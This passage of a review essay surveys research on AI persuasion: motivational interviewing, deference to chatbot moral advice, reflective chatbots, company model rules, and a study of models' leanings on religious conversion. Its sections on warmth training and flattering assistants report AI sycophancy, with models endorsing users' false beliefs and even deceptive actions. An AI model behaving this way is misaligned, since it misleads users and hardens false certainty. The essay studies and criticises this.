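In motivational interviewing, a counsellor asks questions that help people find their own reasons to change. It has a good record as a companion to therapy. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues tried four approaches with GPT-4 and expected motivational interviewing to be the most persuasive. The others were a single generic message, a single message tailored to the person, and a conversation in which the model argued directly. One experiment, with 1,862 people, was about immigration, and another, with 1,819, was about politics in school classrooms. The model always argued against the participant's own position.

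Most of the approaches moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Motivational interviewing often had the weakest effect, and on immigration it had no significant effect on attitudes. In the motivational interviewing condition, the model gave people no new information or arguments, and only drew out and responded to what they already thought.

People who seek counselling often want to change already. A smoker who wants to quit can give plenty of reasons if asked, but someone content with their views on immigration can offer far fewer reasons to change them. The method may therefore suit a parent who is torn about a vaccine better than one who is certain it is dangerous. The experiments also used only six turns, which is short for a method that depends on people persuading themselves.

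The generic message did about as well as the direct conversation, unlike in the experiments on political shootings, where a general fact sheet barely worked. Perhaps a good general argument about immigration policy is relevant to almost everyone, while a list of facts about a shooting is not. Conversation did have one advantage in the schools experiment, where both kinds of conversation made people more willing to see their opponents as reasonable and worthy of respect, while the single messages did not.

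### Why facts win in some experiments and stories in others

In door-to-door canvassing, arguments without stories had no measurable effect. But the AI models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuaded people more with facts than with stories, appeals to moral values or deep canvassing.

The number of arguments may explain part of this, since a canvasser can make only a few points in a five-minute conversation, while an AI system can make dozens. The outcomes also differ, because deep canvassing aims to change how people feel about a group, and a fact about the size of the immigrant population gives people little reason to like immigrants. Fact-checks likewise did little to change feelings, although debunking an antisemitic conspiracy theory improved some people's feelings about Jews.

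Evidence is probably still better than stories for correcting a false factual belief. Stories seem more useful when the obstacle is fear or dislike of the people involved. For example, a member of a church that teaches a young Earth may believe that people who leave such a church end up lonely and without morals. A true account from someone who changed their mind and stayed a Christian could address that belief directly.

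But stories persuade just as well when the person telling them is wrong. A mother can truthfully describe how her son stopped talking soon after a vaccination, and her account, like the canvassers' stories, may persuade other parents because they don't look for the flaw in it. An honest assistant would have to check that a story is typical of the evidence before telling it, and say so if it isn't. Whether appealing to emotion in this way is manipulative is partly an ethical question.

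### Understanding, warmth and agreement

People who call an assistant "empathetic" may mean that it understands them, that it sounds warm, or that it takes their side. An assistant can do one of these without the others. In an invented example, a father in a young-Earth church writes to his assistant that his daughter has come home from university saying the Earth is billions of years old. He wants facts to prove her wrong.

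One assistant might answer, "What a devoted father you are! You're right to stand firm, and here are five facts that support you." This reply is warm and agrees with him, but it shows no understanding. It encourages him into an argument that could drive his daughter further away, and gives him false information to use in it.

Another might write: "How lovely that you two discuss these things! The Earth is actually about 4.5 billion years old, and here is how geologists know." This reply is just as warm, and it is honest, but it explains geology to the father instead of addressing his worry.

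A third might say: "She has the age about right. Does the date bother you, or are you afraid she's leaving the church? Many Christians accept that figure, so you could ask what she still believes before you argue about geology." This reply is fairly dry and concedes nothing about the Earth's age. It is the only one that shows emotional intelligence, because the assistant guesses what he fears, checks the guess with him and offers something he can use.

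Most experiments on empathetic AI vary only warmth or agreement, since researchers can build them into a model's instructions or training. Understanding is harder to vary, because researchers would have to find out what each participant needed and then judge whether the reply recognised it. The canvassing study varied the quality of listening, and Crabtree and colleagues measured how well the model matched people's values, but neither tested whether an assistant that understands someone better is more likely to correct their false beliefs.

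### What happens when developers train for warmth

Warmth and agreement are separate in principle, but training a model to be warmer can also make it more likely to agree with users. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher showed this in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025). They retrained five language models of different sizes on replies rewritten in a warmer tone, then compared each model with its original version on questions about facts, conspiracy theories and medicine.

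The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on these tasks. They were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded sad. Standard tests of ability showed little change, so a developer who relied on them could miss the problem. Versions trained to be colder stayed about as accurate as the originals, so retraining doesn't always reduce accuracy.

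The models may have learned this from people, who often soften or withhold an unwelcome truth to be kind. The errors increased in the situation where an emotionally intelligent assistant should be most useful. Someone who is frightened about a diagnosis and has read that a special diet cures cancer needs comfort, but also needs to know that the diet doesn't work.

The experiment shows that changing a model's manner can make it less accurate, but not that a warm model has to be inaccurate. The researchers trained for warmth alone, while a developer could reward warmth and accuracy together and include examples in which a kind reply contradicts the user.

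### Flattering assistants

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Cheng and colleagues studied how it affects people's judgement of their own behaviour in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They first compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often, even when the user mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

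The researchers then tested how this affects the person asking, in two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

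Quarrels differ from contested beliefs because the chatbot hears only one side and nobody can look up the answer. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political beliefs, with 3,285 people, four topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots more, and after talking to one they were more likely to rate themselves above average on qualities such as intelligence and empathy.

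Rathje and colleagues also separated the effects of flattery from those of the facts that came with it. One-sided facts made people more extreme and more certain, while validation made them enjoy the conversation. Similarly, listening improved trust without clearly adding to persuasion. In both cases, how the persuader treated people affected how they felt about the persuader, and the content had more to do with what they ended up believing. Jones and colleagues found a link between flattery and an adviser's success, but this is weaker evidence because it was only a correlation.

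If this division holds up, an honest assistant doesn't need to flatter people to change their minds. The danger is that people will prefer an assistant that flatters them, and then take in its one-sided facts as well. Companies have a commercial reason to supply a flattering assistant, since they usually want users to come back.

Users may not notice that they have chosen a sycophantic chatbot. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and ones that challenged them as highly biased. This is a serious problem for an honest assistant, because a chatbot that seems biased is less persuasive. Someone who has used a flattering assistant for months may see an accurate correction from a different one as biased.

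An assistant might seem less biased when it disagrees with people if it first shows that it understands them. The listening experiment gives some reason to hope so, because people trusted a canvasser more after good listening, even though the canvasser wanted to change their minds. But that was one call with a human, and it is an open question whether people would trust a machine as much if it regularly told them they were wrong.

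## Experiments in which the AI helps people think instead of arguing

An assistant might seem less biased if it didn't argue. It could ask people why they believe something, lay out considerations on several sides, or restate the view they reject, and leave the conclusion to them. Helping someone reflect this way differs from persuasion because the assistant hasn't been assigned a conclusion to argue for. The conversation can go well even if the person doesn't change their mind.

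Ben, from the earlier example, thinks the health agency would hide a link between vaccines and autism. An assistant could ask him two questions instead of repeating the agency's denial: what he would expect to see if there were a cover-up, and whether researchers in countries with other agencies have found a link. He can look into both without trusting the assistant. But asking the second question already steers him a little toward the agency's view, because those researchers haven't found a link.

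A chatbot that only asks questions may still be designed to persuade. The motivational interviewing chatbot gave no arguments, but it was instructed to move people away from their own position. *Why This and Not That?* (2026), by contrast, describes a chatbot built to help people reflect on personal decisions, which told anyone who asked for its opinion that it couldn't give one.

### What would count as success

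When the AI isn't arguing for a particular belief, researchers can't measure success by counting how many people moved toward it. The most demanding alternative is accuracy, meaning that people's beliefs fit the evidence better afterwards. Researchers can check this for the age of the Earth but not for the existence of God. On moral or religious questions, they can test whether people have better-supported reasons, for example whether they know the best objection to their view and can answer it. They can also ask whether people still endorse their view months later, after thinking it over and talking to others.

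Someone could meet the last two standards and fail the first. For example, a person who believes in a young Earth might finish a reflective conversation with more sophisticated arguments and still hold that false belief a year later.

Reflection also fails if the person defers to the assistant, adopting its opinion because the assistant holds it rather than judging the reasons for themselves. Deference is often sensible, since hardly anyone can check what a physicist tells them about exotic states of matter. Many philosophers are less comfortable with it in ethics, where a person who thinks eating meat is wrong only because a friend said so seems to have missed something. In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai argue that moral advice improves people's motivation when it inspires them to act well, but not when it only tells them what to do.

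### Deference to moral advice

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments on whether people defer to an AI or judge its reasons. In the first, 189 people in Britain read six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds they could get $300 online. With each dilemma, participants read four sentences of advice in favour of either the generous or the selfish option. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants were told that it came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy.

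On a 100-point scale, people who received selfish advice gave answers about 13 to 15 points more selfish than people who received generous advice. It made no significant difference whether the advice supposedly came from ChatGPT or the philosopher, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

The second experiment tested whether an adviser's track record matters. The 490 participants answered a dilemma and then tried out an assistant called AdviceAI. It gave some of them useful answers and others ridiculous ones, such as recommending daily interpretive dance to a person whose teammates weren't doing their share. Everyone then read sensible-looking advice favoring one side or the other of the original dilemma, and answered the dilemma again.

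The bad record greatly lowered people's opinion of AdviceAI but didn't make its advice less effective. Selfish and generous advice pushed people's answers about 24 points apart when the assistant had a good record and about 29 points apart when it had a bad one. That difference could be chance, but the margin of error suggests that if the bad record weakened the advice at all, it did so by no more than about 5 points. Jones and colleagues found something similar with factual questions: people who never learned the right answers kept trusting an adviser that was always wrong.

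In the third experiment, AdviceAI first gave 663 people useful answers, then recommended the selfish option in one of three ways. One group got the original advice, whose reasons included that the extra $100 could pay for education and that the uncle would probably understand. Another got a bare recommendation, padded to the same length with a neutral summary of the dilemma. The third got absurd reasons, including that laptops may become sentient and resent a low price.

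The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points toward the selfish option. The version with good reasons did not move them significantly further. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way, but the researchers had not predicted this and advise caution about it.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people were deferring rather than being persuaded, because good reasons worked no better than none. People also don't seem to have been relying on the adviser's reputation, because a bad record didn't matter. The researchers think people glance at each piece of advice and go along with it if nothing looks obviously wrong.

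### How strong the evidence for deference is

The bare recommendation still contained the main reason to break the promise, the extra money, because its summary of the dilemma repeated that the uncle had offered $200 and that the laptop could sell for $300 online. Someone who read it and weighed the dilemma carefully could have changed their mind as much as someone who deferred to the recommendation.

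The "good reasons" were also weak. They came from the selfish advice in the first experiment, whose participants rated selfish advice 39 out of 100 for quality on average, compared with 79 for generous advice. Adding weak reasons to a recommendation may have little effect, even on people who judge reasons carefully.

The published averages imply that the version with good reasons moved people by about 10 points, 3 more than the bare recommendation. A rough calculation puts the margin of error for that difference at about −1 to 7 points, so the reasons may have added nothing or doubled the recommendation's effect.

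Another problem is that everyone in the third experiment received a recommendation. People started well over on the generous side, so some of the 7 points may be ordinary drift toward the middle, and we can't tell how much without a group that received no advice.

A simpler experiment avoids some of these problems. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 Americans whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Participants first read advice for or against pushing him, from ChatGPT or an unnamed moral adviser. The researchers simply deleted the argument from some of the advice, leaving the recommendation. The table shows how many people then thought it right to push the stranger:

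| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, no argument | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |

Drift can't explain a gap of more than 50 percentage points between people who received opposite advice, and here the recommendation came without a helpful summary. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find moral dilemmas unpleasant and so welcome any advice that lets them escape one. This is fairly strong evidence that people defer to the advice, but on a question few people have had to think about. It doesn't show that someone would give up a long-held moral conviction because a chatbot told them to.

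People seem to need reasons to change a factual belief they already hold. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the debunking dialogue, one of which closely resembles the bare recommendation. In that version, the model told believers that their conspiracy theory was false and tried to persuade them, but its instructions ruled out evidence and reasoned argument. Belief fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard dialogue. Some of the 3.8 points may be drift, since in a second experiment belief fell by 1.4 points among people who had only discussed an unrelated subject.

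The 2024 study found that the debunking dialogue also works on people with little trust in AI. Deference therefore seems a larger risk when someone asks an assistant what to do in an unfamiliar moral situation than when the assistant corrects a false belief they already hold. In the first case, an assistant meant to help people think would do better to ask questions before giving its opinion, if it gives one at all.

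### Chatbots that ask questions

Street epistemologists ask people, often strangers, how they arrived at a belief and whether that was a reliable way to find out. There was little more than anecdotal evidence for the method until Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) tested parts of it on an American sample of 2,036 people in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*.

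Participants rated their agreement with seven conspiracy theories from 0 to 10. For each person, the researchers picked a theory that the person mostly accepted, with a rating as close to 8 as possible. They randomly assigned people to one of three tasks. Some discussed the theory with a chatbot that asked about their reasons for believing it and then about their doubts. Others wrote down their doubts on their own, and the rest wrote down their reasons for believing it. A separate group wrote about their doubts about an ordinary food claim, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism.

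Belief fell significantly in all four groups, and no two groups differed significantly, so the chatbot had no clear advantage over a blank text box. Even people who had listed only reasons in favour of a theory believed it less afterwards.

One possible explanation, which Meyer and colleagues take from earlier research, is that people overestimate how well they understand things and become less sure when they try to explain them. That research has a mixed record, and they cite three failed preregistered attempts to replicate one of its best-known results. The ratings may also have fallen because the researchers chose claims people had rated highly, and unusually high ratings tend to be lower the second time. The experiment had no comparison group that did an unrelated task, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

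Reflection lowered belief in the food claims about as much as it lowered belief in conspiracy theories, so it seems to have made people less sure in general without helping them tell true claims from false ones. The researchers acknowledge that someone could use the same method to weaken true beliefs.

People who tend to see plots behind events did not change their beliefs significantly in any group, while people with a weaker tendency did. The researchers measured this tendency with statements such as "Much of our lives are being controlled by plots hatched in secret places". A few of the averages for the most conspiracy-minded people pointed toward stronger belief. Evidence did seem to influence such people in the 2024 debunking study, although the samples and scales differ.

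The chatbot wasn't neutral either. Its instructions, published as *Instructions to “street epistemologist” chatbot* (2024), told it to guide people gently toward contradictions in their beliefs and point out beliefs that might lack justification. They didn't assign it a conclusion about any theory, but a chatbot looking for weaknesses might also unsettle a well-founded belief that someone couldn't explain well.

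### Reflection in groups

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested a more neutral design. Before discussing a policy in groups of three, some of the 1,173 American participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that helped them state their view, separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and imagine how an opponent might reason. The chatbot did not try to change their minds, and if they asked for a fact, it suggested they look it up themselves. Of the other participants, some answered similar questions in writing and others watched an unrelated video. The policies included work requirements for Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes.

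Groups that had talked to the chatbot had better discussions, with fuller justifications and more respect for counterarguments. Their discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those of the video groups and 0.27 higher than those of the writing groups. A randomly chosen chatbot group would have a better discussion than a randomly chosen video group about 59 times in 100. The improvement came from groups whose members disagreed. People who had used the chatbot also reported more empathy for opponents and a better understanding of opponents' reasoning.

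The language model that led the reflection also scored the discussions, so it might have given higher scores to people who had picked up its way of putting things. Li and colleagues checked a sample of its scores against human judgement and another model, which makes this less of a worry. Opinions changed during the reflection in the chatbot group, but during the discussion in the other groups. The researchers did not score the opinions for accuracy, and a respectful discussion can still end in a false conclusion.

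Other systems mediate between people who disagree. The best known, the Habermas Machine, turns a group's written opinions into a statement they might all accept, then revises it in response to their criticisms. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues found that participants' views moved closer together after they used it. In *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues had a model suggest more considerate wordings to people on opposite sides of the gun control debate as they chatted online. The conversations went better, but people's views on gun control did not shift.

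Neither result shows that people moved closer to the truth. People can come to agree on a false belief as easily as on a true one, and an AI system's manner may encourage them to agree. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), groups discussed moral dilemmas with AI teammates, and the supportive AIs tended to strengthen the group's consensus around shared values.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a way to judge changes of opinion when people disagree about the right answer. It compares them with the changes seen in deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts who disagree. If ordinary conversations with an AI move people in the same direction, that is some reason to think the AI's influence is good.

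Researchers had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, about a policy topic or, in the control group, about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade. Across 65 proposals, opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls, and the control group showed no such pattern. The polls had also narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 0 to 10 scale, but the AI conversations left it almost unchanged. The researchers suggest that the models may have agreed with their users more than a political opponent would, but did not test this.

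Hewitt and colleagues regard the shared direction as evidence that the models are broadly good for people's thinking. It is encouraging, particularly because participants in deliberative polls often know more afterwards. But the models and the experts who brief the polls may rely on the same mainstream sources, and would then share any mistakes in them. There is also reason to be wary of a chatbot's influence on how chatbots should behave, which was the subject of half the topics.

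### Whether reflection makes beliefs truer

These experiments give little evidence that reflecting with an AI leads to truer beliefs. Such reflection can make people less certain and more considerate toward opponents, which is worth having. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which Socratic questioning made people better at judging whether an argument was logical. But a valid argument can start from a false premise, and a person who has never heard how geologists date rocks won't learn it by examining their own assumptions.

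Reflection can also make people better at defending what they already think, as Kunda's account of motivated reasoning predicts. Some psychologists argue that human reasoning evolved mainly to justify ourselves to others, so it works poorly when nobody argues back. A chatbot that asks for reasons but never disputes them might only help people rehearse their existing arguments.

An assistant may be able to change factual beliefs effectively while respecting its user's judgement. In one version of the experiment in *Just the facts*, the model was told to inform people instead of persuading them, while still giving relevant facts and counterarguments. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 11.6 points, about as much as when the model was trying to persuade, though the margin of error is wide enough to hide a difference of several points. Still, the effect seems to shrink only a little when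 the model isn't trying to persuade, and much more when it leaves out the facts.

A proper test would have to include true beliefs as well as false ones. Researchers could choose factual claims with well-supported answers, find people who are fairly sure of some true claims and some false ones, and calculate:

gain in discernment = (change in confidence in true claims) − (change in confidence in false claims)

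If reflection lowers confidence from 80 to 65 per cent in both true and false claims, the gain is zero, because the person has only become more doubtful. If confidence falls to 65 per cent in the false claims but only to 78 in the true ones, the gain is −2 − (−15), or 13 points.

The researchers would randomly assign people to one of five groups:

1. A chatbot asks neutral questions and gives no facts.
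2. The same chatbot also answers factual questions when people ask them.
3. A chatbot argues for the well-supported answer.
4. People only state their views aloud, as the control group did in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment on spoken conversations with an AI. This shows how much putting a view into words changes it.
5. People talk to a chatbot about something unrelated, as a control.

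The researchers should separately count people who became more confident in a false claim. They could also ask everyone for the best objection to their own view, and have judges from both sides grade the answers without knowing which group each person was in. Three months later, they would measure confidence again and ask whether people still stood by their reasons. They could use the same procedure for moral questions, without the accuracy score.

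If answers varied as much as they seem to have in the AdviceAI experiments, researchers would need about 840 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Comparing the first two groups would be the most useful for designing an assistant, because it would show whether people who have been helped to see what they don't know go on to ask about it.

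## What deployed assistants are told to do and what they do

In experiments, researchers decide whether a chatbot argues, asks questions or just gives facts. In everyday use, the company that trains the assistant mostly decides this, but users and developers who build products on the model also have some control. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the rules they train their models to follow. Neither company tells its assistant to look for false beliefs to correct.

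### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's own fixed rules come first, followed by instructions from developers (the businesses and other customers who build products on the model) and then those from users. Many of OpenAI's other rules are defaults that developers or users can change.

One of OpenAI's rules is that the assistant must never steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. Steering includes manipulating people, hiding relevant facts, selectively emphasising or leaving out viewpoints, and refusing to engage with controversial topics. An assistant that used true but misleading facts to discourage vaccination would therefore break this rule.

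The assistant's default response should depend on the kind of belief. When a user asks whether the Earth is flat, it should give the answer with the strongest scientific support. When a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a side. It should still say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. Where there are several serious views, it should present the best case for each and give them space in proportion to their acceptance and the evidence for them.

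Under OpenAI's guidelines, the assistant may explain that a theory has no factual support, but it shouldn't try to persuade the user unless the user asks for an argument. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says that taxes are bad and invites the assistant to change their mind, and the assistant tries. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* was blunter in 2024, listing "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among its principles.

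These rules leave little room for the optimist's chatbot, which would work toward deconverting a believer, perhaps after persuading them to stay in touch. OpenAI's rules forbid an assistant from having a relationship with a user that weakens the user's desire for human company, and neither developers nor users can switch this rule off. A chatbot that became a believer's confidant while their ties to family and church weakened would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

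But an assistant could follow all of these rules and still change many minds. It has to give the evidence when someone asks a factual question, and in *Just the facts*, a model told to inform people lowered their belief in conspiracy theories about as much as one told to persuade them. The rules mostly limit which subjects the assistant raises and how long it pursues them. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the rules, so the rules are better evidence of what the company wants than of how its models behave.

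### A lesson about a young Earth

Suppose a parent in a young-Earth church asks for a lesson teaching a ten-year-old that the Earth is 6,000 years old. If asked how old the Earth is, an assistant would say about 4.5 billion years. But the parent wants teaching material, and under OpenAI's rules an assistant should generally agree to present a view from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion.

The age of the Earth isn't really a matter of opinion, so this rule doesn't fit the request very well. The closest of OpenAI's examples may be a user who wants an argument that Stalin was a good leader. In OpenAI's approved reply, the assistant writes the argument but mentions that his policies killed millions of people. By analogy, the assistant would write the parent's lesson and note only briefly that geologists have found the Earth to be far older. It could explain how people have calculated the figure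 from the Bible. Inventing a scientific test that confirmed the figure would be much harder to defend, because the parent would probably think the test was real.

The answer may have changed since then. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company updated the document in August 2026 and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the one in this request.

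Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives honesty a more central place. Anthropic asks Claude not to tell even white lies or create false impressions with accurate but selective statements. By default, Claude should keep its opinions to itself on divisive political questions such as abortion, and respect people's ability to reach their own conclusions. Anthropic limits this reticence to questions on which informed people reasonably disagree. Where the evidence is clear, it wants Claude to speak plainly, even if the answer is unwelcome.

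Under Anthropic's rules, writing a one-sided text on request isn't lying, because Claude isn't sincerely asserting what the text says, and explaining a religious teaching to believers isn't endorsing it. Claude could therefore probably write the lesson, but would have to give the real age if the parent asked for it. The two companies' rules lead to much the same reply for different reasons.

Neither approach serves the child very well, because the parent knows the lesson is one-sided, having asked for it that way, but the ten-year-old will read it as fact. An assistant could reduce the problem by writing "our church teaches that the Earth is 6,000 years old", which is true and might well be acceptable to the parent. If the parent wants the claim stated as fact, the assistant has to weigh a family's freedom to teach its religion against the interests of a child who hasn't agreed to be taught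 this way.

The case is harder if a church school builds a tutor on OpenAI's model and instructs it to teach that the Earth is young. The school's instructions take priority over the pupil's, and OpenAI lets developers adjust the assistant to their preferred viewpoint. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT, its own product, where it doesn't want outside customisation to introduce biases or omissions that could stop people from forming informed opinions. It encourages but doesn't require developers to follow the same principle in their own products.

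A pupil might ask the tutor whether scientists agree with the lesson. In an OpenAI example about confidential instructions, the assistant should refuse to answer rather than lie. Under the same approach, the tutor could send the pupil to a teacher but shouldn't say that scientists agree. The pupil might then never hear the geologists' figure from the tutor, even though the tutor hadn't lied.

OpenAI gives developers this much freedom partly because it trusts that products with overly restrictive rules will lose out in an open market. The optimist made a similar assumption. That assumption holds less well for customers who choose a product because of its restrictions, as the pessimist's believers do.

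### Advice to people who are thinking of changing religion

In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) sent 182 messages to 20 models from eight developers, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In each message, a simulated user said they had belonged to one religion all their life, now felt drawn to another, and wanted to know what the model thought. The messages covered every possible switch among 14 categories, including atheism and agnosticism. The models had no other information about the user.

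Another model, GPT-5.4, scored each of the 3,640 replies from 1, for strongly discouraging the change, to 7, for strongly encouraging it. Each score counts toward two results, one for leaving the first religion and one for joining the second. The researchers could then calculate:

preference for a religion = (average score when users consider joining it) − (average score when users consider leaving it)

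If a model averaged 5 for people thinking of becoming Hindus and 3 for Hindus thinking of leaving, its preference for Hinduism would be +2. A model that encouraged or cautioned both groups equally would score zero.

No model scored zero throughout. On average, the models favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism most, and Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism least. All 20 favoured joining Catholicism over leaving it, and leaving Jehovah's Witnesses over joining. They differed on most of the others. Buddhism averaged close to neutral only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it while GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and two others strongly disfavoured it.

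Israelsen and colleagues express some of the differences as odds, compared with Catholicism:

| | Odds of encouraging someone to leave | Odds of encouraging someone to join |
|---|---|---|
| Jehovah's Witnesses | 58% higher | 67% lower |
| Atheism | 103% higher | 17% lower |

For example, if a model encouraged half of the people who wanted to leave Catholicism, at these odds it would encourage about 61 per cent of those who wanted to leave the Jehovah's Witnesses and 67 per cent of those who wanted to leave atheism.

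On average, the models' replies supported both joining and leaving atheism, but were more supportive of leaving. This result is the most relevant to the 2025 argument, because someone who expects AI to erode religion might suppose that models made by secular technology companies would nudge people toward unbelief. Grok 4.20 was an exception, with replies that favoured atheism and agnosticism. A believer who asks a typical assistant about losing their faith can therefore expect a fairly supportive reply, though a less enthusiastic one than an atheist drawn to the Catholic Church would get.

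Anthropic's models tended to discourage change in general, while the others tended to encourage it. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the encouragement may come from sycophancy, since the user has just said which way they are leaning. Grok 4.20 had the most uneven preferences, and for every religion, more than 20 per cent of its replies were strongly worded (a score of 1, 2, 6 or 7). It told a Catholic who was drawn to Buddhism to treat the decision as "a time for ruthless honesty and prayer", which does not seem neutral.

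The scores seem reasonably trustworthy. Six people from the research group rated 28 of the replies, and GPT-5.4 was within a point of them in 88 per cent of comparisons. The largest difference was over Gemini's replies, at about 0.8 points, although the paper is inconsistent about whether the human raters or GPT-5.4 found those replies more encouraging. The researchers also told GPT-5.4 that it was looking for bias, which may have made it more likely to find some. When they reworded the user's message for a few models and religions, for example by having the user say they had already decided, the religions kept roughly the same relative positions.

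The study can't show whether such replies affect what people do, because its users were simulated. Real users would usually say more about themselves, and the conversations would be longer. The simulated user, not the assistant, brought up the change of religion, so the study also can't show whether an assistant would raise doubts with a contented believer.

### Whether models should treat every religion alike

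David Wingate, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University, leads the academic work of the consortium of religious universities behind the study, but he didn't co-write the paper. In a podcast interview with Sinai and Synapses, he said that a model could reasonably be cautious about every change of religion or supportive of every change, but that mixing the two isn't defensible. He would like the bias to be zero. The paper, however, leaves open whether the differences are bias at all.

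Wingate guesses that the models picked up hostility to Jehovah's Witnesses from the internet. Early language models were badly antisemitic and Islamophobic, and developers worked to correct this after researchers drew attention to it. He suspects that nobody checked for bias against Jehovah's Witnesses. He likewise attributes the result for atheism to the many people online who write that atheists have no morals. But he told Deseret News that the models' preferences also vary by developer, which suggests that each company's training methods contribute to them.

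The replies make it less obvious that equal treatment is right. Israelsen and colleagues print GPT-5.4's reply to a Protestant drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses. It acknowledged the strong community and the seriousness about Bible study, then warned of pressure to conform, limited openness to dissent and the shunning of people who leave. GPT-5.4 scored this reply 2. A reply that advised a Protestant drawn to Orthodox Christianity to attend services, speak to a priest and read two particular books scored 5.

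Shunning does real harm, and a friend who knew about it would mention it. Leaving it out to make a model's average scores more equal would make the model's answers less honest and no kinder. Wingate seems to accept something like this about Scientology, since he told Sinai and Synapses that being honest includes acknowledging controversy. His better complaint, made to Deseret News, is that the models list people's grievances about Jehovah's Witnesses but not about Catholics, Muslims or his own Latter-day Saints, although people have grievances about those groups too.

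A fairer standard would be for models to mention the same downside wherever it occurs. If a model warns people about shunning by Jehovah's Witnesses, it should also warn them about any other community that shuns people who leave, including when the user is thinking of leaving. The study can't show how well models meet this standard, because GPT-5.4 scored only how encouraging each reply was overall. To measure that, researchers would have to list the serious downsides of each change and count how often each model mentioned them.

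An emotionally intelligent assistant would also need to understand why the person feels drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses. They might be lonely, newly married to a Witness, or persuaded by the theology, and the advice should differ accordingly. Wingate points out that models don't always try to understand the person before they answer.

### Subjects that assistants don't raise

An assistant might also affect people's beliefs by never mentioning them. Wingate's consortium tested models on questions that aren't directly about religion but to which religion is relevant, such as how to comfort a colleague whose child has died. The questions came from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations that users agreed to share with researchers. A model got full credit for any reference to religion, even the word "rabbi". Wingate told Sinai and Synapses that models typically scored between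 5 and 10 per cent, and that Grok did best.

He worries that religion will fade from public life if assistants never bring it up, as Coca-Cola might if no search engine ever returned it. Believers would then lose their faith without anyone arguing or even disagreeing with them, which is not how the optimist imagined it happening. This is still conjecture, because the consortium measured what the models wrote, and nobody has tracked the faith of people who read it.

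A low score doesn't always mean the assistant answered badly. The interviewer noted that one of the questions was how old the universe is. An assistant that gives only the scientific figure has answered it, although it gets no credit for religious content. But mentioning religion would be natural, at least as one option among several, in the example of a man who says his career is going well but he feels empty. Wingate would be satisfied with a final sentence offering to explore religious perspectives.

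The low scores suggest that the second of the five steps in the optimist's forecast will often fail. An assistant that rarely mentions religion to a grieving person who might welcome it seems unlikely to bring up the age of the Earth with a believer who wouldn't want to discuss it. OpenAI tells assistants to describe less mainstream religious traditions with context and respect, so Wingate was not quite right to say that neither Claude's constitution nor the Model Spec mentions religion at all, and to infer that nobody had planned this silence. But OpenAI's instruction wouldn't help an assistant decide whether to suggest prayer to a grieving user, or what to say to a Catholic who feels drawn to Buddhism.

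Collections such as WildChat show what people ask when nobody is paying them and no researcher has chosen the subject. Between 5 and 7 per cent of the questions Wingate's team looked at were requests for personal guidance, and many people asked how to find happiness or what the meaning of life is. Transcripts don't show what those people believed before they asked, or what they believed a week later. Even if a user writes "you've convinced me", a reader can't tell what they would have thought without the conversation.

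### Visitors to the DebunkBot website

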